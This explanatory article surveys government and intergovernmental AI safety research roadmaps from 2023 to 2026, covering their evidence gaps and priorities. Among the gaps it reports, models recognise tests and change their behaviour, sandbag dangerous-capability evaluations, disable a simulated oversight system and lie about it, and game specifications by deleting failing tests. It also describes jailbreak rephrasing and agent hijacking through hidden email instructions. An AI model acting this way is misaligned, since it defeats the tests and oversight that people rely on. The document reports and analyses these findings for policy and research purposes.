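# Government and intergovernmental roadmaps of AI safety research priorities

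## What government research roadmaps for AI safety are

A government research roadmap for AI safety is a document in which a government or an international body names the research it wants done on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some roadmaps rank their topics by importance and some come with funding, but many do neither. Most roadmaps now in use date from after November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

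Governments want this research because they have to make decisions about a technology that changes faster than the evidence on it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call the problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Paying for the missing studies is one way to shorten the wait, and it is doubtful that companies will do enough of it unprompted. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that investment in making AI more capable still outpaces work on making it safe. (Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the safety report and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore document.)

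### The basic terms

The Singapore Consensus uses *AI safety research* to mean technical work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. This includes methods for checking whether a chatbot will help someone write malware, but not faster chips or research on AI policy. The paper focuses mainly on *general-purpose AI*, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as a language model that drafts letters, summarises court rulings and writes software. The term excludes systems that only drive a car. An *open-weight model*, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, is one whose parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, anyone can download. People who download such a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall it.

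An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. *Our Research Agenda*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a simple example. The institute's staff asked a range of models for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and another model graded each answer as a refusal, an unsubstantial reply or substantial help.

*Alignment* means making a system's behaviour and goals match what its developers or users intend, for example by training a chatbot not to endorse a user's harmful beliefs just to please them. *Control* means monitoring a system after it is built and intervening where needed. For example, a company might run a second program that watches an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight) and halts it if it does something it shouldn't. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute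 invites work on how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, which is alignment, and on how to stop such actions even when a system does attempt them, which is control.

Roadmaps do not all define terms the same way. The safety report's glossary defines control as any ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which covers much of alignment. The Singapore Consensus states that its definitions apply only to its own text. Two governments that both call for "control research" may therefore want different things.

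An *AI safety institute* is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and conducts or funds research on their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it both conducts and funds technical work, according to its *About* page. The government announced the change of name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), and put more weight on risks to national security. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Japanese and South Korean institutes have kept the word.

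### The Bletchley summit and its mandate

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is mostly about risks from "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. On research, the countries "resolve to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The declaration uses similar verbs elsewhere, such as "affirm", "welcome" and "encourage". It specifies no funding, no timetable beyond a promise to meet again in 2024, and no consequences for countries that do nothing.

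The next day, the chair announced a separate, more definite agreement. The countries would support a "State of the Science" report, with Bengio as chair and a panel of experts from the participating countries to advise him. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. The writers were to summarise existing research rather than produce new material, and to "identify areas of research priority", but they were to make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told the summit that he had taken the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Britain supplied the secretariat and, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page,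 will continue to do so until the countries agree on a long-term home.

Those terms are in some tension. The countries ruled out advice on how to regulate but asked for advice on what to study, and a research priority is also a kind of recommendation, because a funder who follows it has less to spend on everything else.

### Four kinds of document

Documents called "roadmaps" differ greatly in their powers, and much confusion about what governments have committed to comes from mistaking one kind for another.

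A scientific assessment summarises what researchers know and what they don't. The leading example is the *International AI Safety Report*, produced under the Bletchley mandate. It lists evidence gaps, meaning questions where existing research is missing or too weak, "to guide future research". Listing a gap does not make it a priority. A question may be open because nobody has tried to answer it, because many people have tried but the methods do not exist, or because the answer would change no decision. The assessment also binds nobody. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any supporting government, or even of Bengio himself. Any influence it has comes from being a reference work that officials in many countries can cite without having to defend a rival country's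 authorship.

Some roadmaps are lists of priorities chosen by experts or state delegates. The Singapore Consensus is one example. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries commented on a draft, in writing and at a meeting, until the writers had a text with broad support. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of several state institutes. The writers describe the text as "not a policy document" and hope that it can inform research funding. It does not bind the contributors' employers. It is useful because a funding official can more easily defend a topic that competitors have endorsed together. The Singapore Consensus builds on this agreement among competitors with the idea of an *area of mutual interest*, research that rival companies or states gain from sharing. Its example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but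 collaborate on safety information.

An agency's agenda is closer to practice because its writers also decide what their own staff will do. The AI Security Institute chooses topics by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government body is best placed to work on it. But the institute calls its agenda a "snapshot in time" and can change it at will, and it withholds part of the programme as too sensitive to publish. The agenda also gives the institute no power over companies. It tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others under agreements with them, according to a Reuters report published by ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

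National plans and budget memoranda come from the centre of a government and go to its own departments. The clearest example is the yearly American memorandum on research priorities, which the White House science office and budget office issue together. In the press release for the latest one, the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026), officials promise "specific directives". But the memorandum itself, Kratsios and Vought's *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026), sets out priorities for agencies "to consider, as appropriate" when they draw up their budgets for fiscal year 2028. Some of the paperwork requirements are firmer. For example, an agency that wants to expand late-stage development significantly should justify why the work would not happen without federal support. Boston University's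 *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025) describes the previous year's memorandum as a forecast of the President's next budget request. Congress then decides what to appropriate.

A national plan can be even further from spending. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends, among other actions, publishing another plan, a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. The House Science Committee (2026) prepared a January 2026 hearing on how the administration was carrying out the Action Plan, including a question about how the White House science office was coordinating the agencies. None of the releases that the office listed between late May and the end of October 2026 announces the new strategic plan.

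### Naming a topic, ranking it and paying for it

A model that can tell it is being tested for dangerous behaviour may behave well only during the test, which would mislead anyone who relies on the result. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. It is already a practical problem. According to the Singapore paper, Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found so much evaluation awareness in one of Anthropic's Claude models that the group no longer regarded its own tests as reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

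Many governments have named this topic or a similar one. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The White House's September 2025 memorandum on research priorities lists better methods for "AI evaluation and measurement" among its additional priorities and gives reliability, accuracy and robustness as examples (White House, 2025). That heading could cover research on evaluation awareness as well as research on how often a model misreads X-rays, and the wording gives an agency no reason to prefer either.

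The Singapore roadmap only partly ranks its research topics. From dozens of topics, it singles out three groups as critical in light of the past year: preventing misuse and building resilience to it, safety for open-weight models, and methods that still work on AI that resists oversight. The last group includes evaluation awareness. The roadmap does not rank the three groups against each other or attach funding amounts, so a funder with money for only one could not use it to choose between them.

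Funding research is a separate activity, and a government can do it without publicly ranking priorities. The AI Security Institute runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project. The Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* page describes one of the areas the fund supports, which includes testing against models "that might actively try to deceive us". A proposal on evaluation awareness is therefore eligible, but it receives money only if the fund selects it. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first 60 projects received grants in February 2026, and companies had pledged part of the fund.

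A roadmap has worked if it led to *additional funding*, that is, money that nobody would have spent on a research area without the roadmap. Even a grant does not prove this. The institute's staff, for example, might well have opened the same fund if nobody in Singapore had drawn up a list.

Four questions therefore apply to every roadmap. Who wrote it? Which research does it recommend? Does it rank the topics or only list them? Does anyone who wrote it or must follow it control a budget? The last question is the easiest to forget when reading a long and impressive list of priorities.

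### Timeline, November 2023 to late 2026

Most government and intergovernmental priorities for AI safety research appear in six groups of documents: the International AI Safety Report; the Singapore Consensus; the American federal priorities; the British agendas; the Chinese frameworks and plans; and the work of other national institutes, their joint network and a United Nations scientific panel.

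- November 2023: The Bletchley summit produced the declaration and the mandate for the scientific report. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same meeting, as the UK government (2023) announced.
- May 2024: Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, delivered an interim version of the assessment, in the month of the second summit, in Seoul. Its 75 contributors stated openly that they still disagreed on several questions, major ones included.
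- September 2024: China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued its AI Safety Governance Framework. A second version followed in September 2025.
- January 2025: The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared, shortly before the Paris summit in February.
- April 2025: Singapore held its first scientific exchange on AI safety, from which the original Singapore Consensus came.
- May 2025: The renamed British institute released its research agenda.
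- July 2025: The White House published the AI Action Plan. The research memorandum for fiscal year 2027 followed in September.
- February 2026: The second safety report came out ahead of a summit in India. Its writers had narrowed its scope, partly to complement the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
- May 2026: Scientists and officials met again in Singapore, and the revised consensus carries the date of July.
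- July 2026: Kratsios and Vought signed the memorandum for fiscal year 2028. Britain had planned to publish its best practice on evaluations that month, at a meeting of the national institutes.
- September 2026: Canada's prime minister signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly. The following month Canada and Britain renewed a research partnership that dates from 2024, with the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.
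- October 2026: After a run of security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the British government announced plans for more money for its institute, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

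## The International AI Safety Report and its evidence gaps

The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, so it offers research priorities only indirectly. The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, describes what general-purpose AI can do, eight kinds of risk, and existing methods for managing them. The account of each risk includes a passage headed "Evidence gaps", usually a single paragraph. These passages don't rank the gaps or give the cost of closing them. Some gaps could be closed with better statistics, while others need a test that nobody has invented or information that a company won't release.

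The series began with an interim report in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Two short "key updates" came out in October and November 2025. The second full edition was published on 3 February 2026 (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

The updates exist because a yearly report was too slow. To explain the first one, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best systems answered about 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October. The exam is a set of very hard problems from experts in over 100 fields. The October update covered gains like these and what they meant for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management.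 The second edition draws on evidence that appeared before December 2025, so it was already a little out of date when it was released.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments can make mistakes by acting before they have enough evidence. For example, some current rules decide which developers must take extra precautions based on how much computing power went into training a model. This was the best measure lawmakers had, but developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Bengio and colleagues point out that this may make such thresholds less effective.

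Waiting for proof of danger also carries risks. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each tested new models for their ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The tests did not prove that the models were dangerous, but the companies could not rule it out, and they released the models with additional safeguards. A company or government that insisted on proof might have to wait for an attack, or for experiments that are very hard to run.

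The evidence is slow to arrive for two main reasons. Researchers don't understand the systems well enough to predict or explain their behaviour, and developers hold information that outsiders lack, such as what data they trained on and what went wrong during development. Only the first is an ordinary research problem, which grants can help with by funding better tests. Governments need laws or agreements to get companies to disclose what they know.

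Officials can cite the dilemma as a reason to wait, if they fear clumsy regulation, or to act, if they fear an engineered pandemic. Either group can support more research, which may be part of why governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on lists of open questions.

### The narrowing to "emerging risks"

The January 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition no longer treats these as separate subjects and concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explains in his foreword that the report was narrowed because high uncertainty at the frontier makes careful analysis especially valuable there, and to duplicate less of others' work, including that of the United Nations' scientific panel. That panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has now published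 its first document, the *Preliminary Report*.

The change is open to reasonable objections. Bias and invasions of privacy harm people now, and the Bletchley Declaration recognised fairness and privacy alongside the dangers of frontier models. A topic dropped from the report also loses its evidence-gap paragraph. Officials who use the report as a funding checklist might overlook research on whether a hiring model treats applicants fairly, for example, unless another body takes it up.

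The boundary of the report's scope is also unclear. The report still covers fake sexual images of real people, as a kind of crime, although they are plainly an invasion of privacy. Copyright comes up again in the discussion of why companies keep quiet about their training data. Some risks that concern the most advanced AI are not the subject of any of the eight risk sections. Bengio raised two of them in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), speaking as a researcher rather than as the report's chair. He worried that politicians might use AI to tighten their hold on power and that companies might use it to preserve monopolies, and he thought these problems got too little attention.

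On balance, the narrower scope is defensible, since the report already runs to 220 pages and officials can read about copyright elsewhere. But leaving out a subject was an editorial decision and should not be taken as a finding that the subject needs no research.

### Gaps on misuse

For cyberattacks, researchers mainly lack a reliable way to measure what AI systems can do. Testers give the systems hacking exercises, but scores can be too high if a model's training data included the answers, or too low if the testers fail to bring out everything the model can do. By adding software that helps a model plan and use tools, outside groups have reportedly got more out of some models than pre-release testing did. Success in one exercise also does not predict success in another. One system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional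 one.

Data on real attacks is also weak. By one security company's count, ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose 87% in a year, but nobody can say how much of the rise is due to AI. Bengio and colleagues note that most evidence of attackers' use of AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely allow confident conclusions about AI's role. An apparent increase may also come from better detection.

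Biological and chemical weapons risks are harder to study because researchers mostly can't run the most informative experiment. An uplift study gives one group an AI system and another only the internet, sets both the same task, and compares the results. Setting the real task could break national security laws or weapons treaties, so researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they were small and their participants may not have been typical. A later study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that resemble acquiring a bioweapon.

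OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but this result is hard to interpret. Someone with a corrected protocol still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how far those barriers would stop a novice. They also disagree about whether AI mainly speeds up people who already have expertise or lets beginners do what they otherwise couldn't. This matters for policy because a model that refuses elementary questions will obstruct a beginner much more than a trained virologist. Larger studies would help, but they are expensive, and some of the relevant data is classified. Chemical weapons have had less attention than biological ones, so additional funding might achieve more there.

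Most of the evidence on manipulation comes from laboratory experiments, some of them very large. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), a study the safety report cites, had 76,977 participants and found that AI-written arguments moved opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. Outside the laboratory, AI providers that investigated influence operations using their systems found little evidence that people had widely shared the material. This may be because writing propaganda is easier than getting people to look at it.

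Researchers still don't know how AI persuasion works, or whether AI systems are as good at spreading false beliefs as true ones. They also need to test whether the effects also occur under realistic conditions, including on social media platforms that filter what people see. Ethics limits these tests, since a fully realistic experiment would mean manipulating people who didn't know they were in one.

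Bengio and colleagues say that basic statistics are lacking on scams, fake sexual images and similar crimes. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them, but figures like this are rare. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and fraud victims are often too embarrassed to report what happened. There is almost no reliable data on how common AI-enabled extortion is, or on abuse imagery that pupils make of one another in schools. Population surveys could fill much of this gap without any advance in computer science, so it is one of the cheaper gaps to address.

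### Gaps on malfunctions

Chatbots are already known to make mistakes such as inventing legal cases, but agents pose a newer problem because their mistakes can do harm before anyone can step in. There are few tests of agents' reliability, and they follow no common standard. Some faults, such as relying on outdated information, may show up only in real use. Groups of agents could also fail together because they share the same model, or collude in ways nobody intended, but there is little evidence on how often either happens. Computer scientists studied systems of interacting programs long before chatbots existed, but it isn't clear how much of that work applies to agents that run on language models.

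Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require AI systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity, such as one with access to computers onto which they could copy themselves. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the necessary abilities.

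This gap is more fundamental than the others because there are no past cases to count. Researchers lack detailed accounts of how such an event would unfold and agreed thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous enough to require precautions. They also cannot tell whether behaviour in today's experiments foreshadows anything worse. In one experiment, Meinke and colleagues (2024) told models to pursue a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight system and then produced false statements about having done so. The instruction arguably invited this behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the models could do such things, which is the first of the three conditions, but it is much weaker evidence on the second. Progress would require methods for detecting the same behaviour when nobody has prompted it.

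### Gaps on work and human autonomy

Studies of AI's effect on jobs seem to conflict. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment was falling among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not among their older colleagues. Both findings could be true, because a fall among junior writers and programmers can be too small to show in a national total.

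Most studies measure *exposure*, meaning how many of a job's tasks AI could technically perform or assist with, rather than whether workers actually use it. Data on adoption by occupation is scarce, particularly outside the United States. There is little research on which new jobs AI creates, and studies of retraining, a popular remedy, have mixed results. Governments are unusually well placed to help because many already run large labour surveys and could add questions about AI.

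Human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them, is harder to study. Researchers don't agree on how to define it for people who use AI, so they can't easily measure changes in it. One clinical study found that after three months of AI support, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Only a longer study could show whether this loss of skill is lasting or whether a few weeks of practice would reverse it.

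The other obstacle is that independent researchers have limited access to records of real conversations, so they generally can't check the figures companies publish. OpenAI, for example, reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Studies of "AI companions", chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, have found more loneliness among heavy users in some cases and less in others. Lonely people may also be more likely to start using them, which is another reason to follow the same people over several years.

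### Gaps in risk management

A government that can't measure a risk precisely can still reduce it if it knows which precautions work. But Bengio and colleagues find that evidence of their effectiveness is also limited, partly because few systems exist for reporting and monitoring incidents.

Developers have made it harder to extract harmful answers from their models, but users can still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a request in the past tense. In mature safety-critical industries, engineers often have to show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability. Nobody can yet give a comparable guarantee that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and more data won't provide one without a better method.

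Companies respond by layering safeguards, so that a filter may catch what the model's training misses. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. Suppose two safeguards each stop 90% of harmful requests. If their failures are unrelated, 1 request in 100 gets through both, but if the same trick defeats both, 1 in 10 does. Testing each safeguard separately can't distinguish these cases.

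Open-weight models create a gap in data on how people use AI. Once people download a model, they can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they ask or trace misuse back to them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is little help when users can undo that training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, since it can stop a model from acquiring some dangerous knowledge. But open-weight models narrow a gap in research access, because independent researchers can study them directly without asking a company for permission. Restricting these models would therefore hinder some safety research as well as some misuse.

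Societal resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harms that other precautions fail to prevent. More measures to build it have been proposed than tested, and the test results have been discouraging. In one study, warning labels raised people's success at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to only 21.6%. Software for detecting deepfakes performs about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on the datasets researchers usually test it with. Teaching people about AI might protect them from manipulation, but there is little evidence that it does. These measures need trials in schools, workplaces and public services, repeated as the technology changes.

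### Pre-deployment tests, 2024 to 2026

Many of these gaps depend on how far anyone can trust the tests that developers run before releasing a model. Companies and governments base release decisions partly on these tests. The report's successive editions show how understanding of the tests' weaknesses changed.

The interim report of May 2024 warned that research had not yet produced rigorous ways to assess a general-purpose system's effects on society, partly because these systems have so many uses. The January 2025 report described most testing as spot checks, in which an evaluator tries the model in a limited set of situations. Such checks can miss hazards and can overstate or understate what the model can do. The main weakness at this stage seemed to be that tests covered too few situations. If testers try a thousand requests and users send millions, some failures will appear only in use,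 but testers with more time and money could find more of them.

By October 2025 there was a second weakness, which Bengio and colleagues explained when the first key update came out. Some models could now tell when they were being tested and change their behaviour accordingly. Bengio and colleagues thought this might make such systems harder to monitor, though the practical consequences were still unclear. At the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year. He said models had since shown early signs of deception and of awareness that they were being tested, among other abilities.

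The November update focused on safeguards, and the problem remained in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues now call the difference between test results and real behaviour the "evaluation gap", and it has several causes. Some tests don't measure what they claim to, for example because a model can find shortcuts to the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Others measure something real, but the results don't carry over to actual use. When researchers trained language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

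Evaluation awareness is more troubling, because it can undermine even a well-designed test. Schoen and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model questions from a test of dangerous capabilities and told it that a high score might lead to the removal of those capabilities. In its intermediate reasoning, the model produced text about whether it should do badly on purpose to be deployed. In other experiments, models did score lower when a high score would have brought restrictions. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore not enough to tell whether the model can't do the task or can but didn't do it during the test.

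Funders should therefore want more than a larger collection of similar tests, which would improve coverage but do little about a model that behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Evaluators have begun to design tests that detect or discourage this behaviour, but early versions only reduce it. Penalising a model for the behaviour can backfire, because the model may learn to produce outputs that get past the monitor instead of doing what the developer intended. Another approach is to examine a model's internal workings directly, but the techniques are still unreliable.

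By early 2026, researchers had established that leading models from more than one company could recognise when they were being tested, and that in experiments this could change the results. They did not know what caused this ability, whether developers could prevent it, or how often it distorted the tests that real release decisions depend on.

### Evidence since February 2026

The February 2026 edition is still the latest full one, so later evidence on its gaps has to come from other sources. Those sources have mostly confirmed that evaluation awareness is a problem. Apollo Research, for example, lost confidence in its own tests of a Claude model. OpenAI says that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, which credits the technology site The Decoder, though a headline alone is weak evidence. There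 is still no dependable way to prevent evaluation awareness.

The account of cyberattacks needs the most care from a reader in late 2026, because it predates that year's security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. The closest case they described was reported by an AI developer in November 2025. An attacker had used the company's models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, and people stepped in only at critical points. The 2026 incidents are a better starting point than the edition's summary for judging what AI systems can now do in an attack. They do much less to fill the gap in statistics, because a handful of serious cases can't show how much AI has changed the overall number of attacks.

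## United States federal priorities from 2023 to 2026

Unlike the scientists who wrote the International AI Safety Report, the White House can guide American agencies' budget requests, so the wording of its research priorities can affect which projects those agencies propose. That wording changed when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president in January 2025. Biden's officials wanted research that would protect people's rights and safety from AI, while Trump's want research that keeps the United States ahead of its rivals. Several of the technical topics that Trump's officials ask for were already on Biden's list.

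### The Biden administration's plan and memorandum

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is the fullest statement of the Biden administration's priorities. The council, which coordinates research across federal agencies, kept the eight strategies of the previous plan and added a ninth, on working with other countries. The plan begins by stating that, to seize the opportunities of AI, the country "must first work to manage its risks".

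Fairness is a theme in much of the plan. The council asked for ways to measure fairness, bias and privacy, and for research on *explainability*, or making an AI system's decisions understandable to people. It also suggested digitising "redline" maps, on which a federal lender in the 1930s marked the neighbourhoods it considered bad risks for home loans. Researchers could use the maps to study past discrimination, so that new systems don't repeat it.

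A separate strategy, on safety and security, centers on how much testing is enough before anyone uses a system that may answer the same question differently each time, or that nobody can fully explain. The council suggested research on *formal verification*, meaning mathematical proof that a program stays within set limits, and on *red teaming*, in which trusted people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also wanted methods for checking that AI components that are safe separately are still safe when they work together. The council was also concerned about attackers who change how an AI system classifies an image by altering it in ways people can't see. Resistance to such attacks is called *adversarial robustness*.

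The plan gives much less space to loss of control. One short paragraph, out of about 40 pages, mentions existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work), which might arise through systems that modify themselves. It also mentions *specification gaming*, in which a system meets its numerical target without doing the intended task. For example, a coding program might delete the tests it fails. The council wrote that these risks were difficult to quantify and needed more research, but it didn't suggest what kind. It also called for metrics of "goal alignment", but in a passage about protecting AI systems from attackers.

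The budget memorandum that followed in August 2023 was vaguer about technical work. Shalanda Young, who ran the White House budget office, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran its science office, told agencies what to emphasise in their budget requests in *Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2025 Budget* (Young and Prabhakar, 2023). "Trustworthy" AI that protects rights and safety came first on their list, as Axios reported. They wanted tools to help officials design regulation against AI's threats to "truth, trust, and democracy", as well as to safety, privacy, civil rights and economic opportunity.

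In their memorandum, Young and Prabhakar didn't mention robustness, evaluations or *interpretability*, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. An agency could have included a study of adversarial attacks under "safety and security", but they didn't request one. The strategic plan is probably the source of any impression that the White House gave agencies detailed orders for technical safety research in 2023, but others were responsible for the budget requests.

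### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The institute's strategic vision of May 2024 set three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading safety practices, and supporting the organisations working on them. National security was already part of the administration's case for this work. A 2024 presidential memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with the use of AI for national security, and its full title also included fostering "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness".

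Trump revoked the executive order that had called for this memorandum. *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the institute then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at Trump's direction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name in June 2025 and presented the centre as supportive of innovation.

Its stated purpose changed too. In March 2026, NIST (2026) gave an advisory committee a list of CAISI's five focus areas:

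- supporting the spread of AI through the American economy
- shaping international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the item on secure deployment clearly resembles the old institute's mission, but the centre's actual work has changed less. CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and chairs a taskforce on these risks whose members include the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. CAISI's agreements with AI companies give its staff access to models before release and waive the usual terms of service so that staff can try to break the models' safeguards.

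One of its main projects concerns *agent hijacking*. If an AI agent is allowed to read and answer someone's email, an attacker can send that person a message with hidden instructions, such as an order to forward private files, and the agent may obey. To study this safely, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic documents. Its staff then wrote an evolutionary search program that finds promising attacks and improves on them, which lets them measure how much effort it takes to defeat each model. A fixed list of attacks tends to make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker who fails will try something else.

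The project's first results came out in January 2025, months before the name change. CAISI has also published research on how agents cheat on tests, which is directly relevant to the evaluation gap, and NIST has published work on monitoring AI systems after release. One of the listed aims of another NIST branch is still to measure AI "trustworthiness", a term the Biden administration favoured.

Work on Chinese models has become more prominent. CAISI has evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and NIST says that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones in its hijacking tests. That may well be right, but CAISI's other tasks include helping American AI win customers abroad, so foreign governments will have reason to want someone else to repeat the comparison.

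### The AI Action Plan

In April 2025 the administration started to replace the 2023 strategic plan. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, asked the public how to rewrite it so that the United States would be the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (NITRD, 2025) contains 332 responses and lists the new plan's aims: faster innovation, economic and national security, human flourishing and continued American dominance. Managing AI's risks, which came first in the 2023 plan, isn't among them. The office did ask people to concentrate on the federal government's "unique role" in research, so respondents could still argue for safety research that companies won't fund.

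The AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, before any new research plan. Its section on interpretability, control and robustness begins by noting that specialists often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. The White House argues that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and in other work "where lives are at stake". For example, an officer who relies on a model to identify enemy vehicles needs to know when it might mistake a school bus for one.

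The section recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative military research, lead a programme on all three topics with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also recommends that the forthcoming strategic plan prioritise these topics, and that several agencies organise a hackathon at which American academics look for weaknesses in AI systems.

In another section, on evaluations, the White House wants NIST and other science agencies to develop the science of measuring AI systems, build secure places to test them, and help each federal agency run its own tests. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, explained the need at an event on the plan. According to Zhang, he said the best existing method was to have a biologist question a model and see how it answered. He asked whether anyone could do that at scale or agree on an international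 standard for it, and called these open questions of *metrology*, the science of measurement.

The White House plan is more specific about misuse than either of the 2023 documents. The White House wants CAISI to work with leading developers to test whether their models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The plan would also require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both the order and the customer. The government would enforce this rule instead of accepting suppliers' promises. That is surprisingly firm for a plan whose first section is about removing regulation.

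The plan addresses one of the gaps on work that the safety report identified. It recommends that the Census Bureau and other statistical agencies use data they already collect to study how AI affects jobs and wages, and that the Department of Labor set up a research hub on the subject.

Fairness fared worst of the research priorities. The plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST still listed the revised framework as future work in March 2026. The administration is still interested in bias, but uses the word differently. It wants federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias". That instruction would easily cover a study of whether a model favours one political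 party, but not a study of whether it rejects more job applicants from one ethnic group.

The plan's wording can also mislead when it directs CAISI to test Chinese models for "alignment" with the Communist Party's talking points. Here the word means only agreement with those views, so this isn't a request for technical alignment research.

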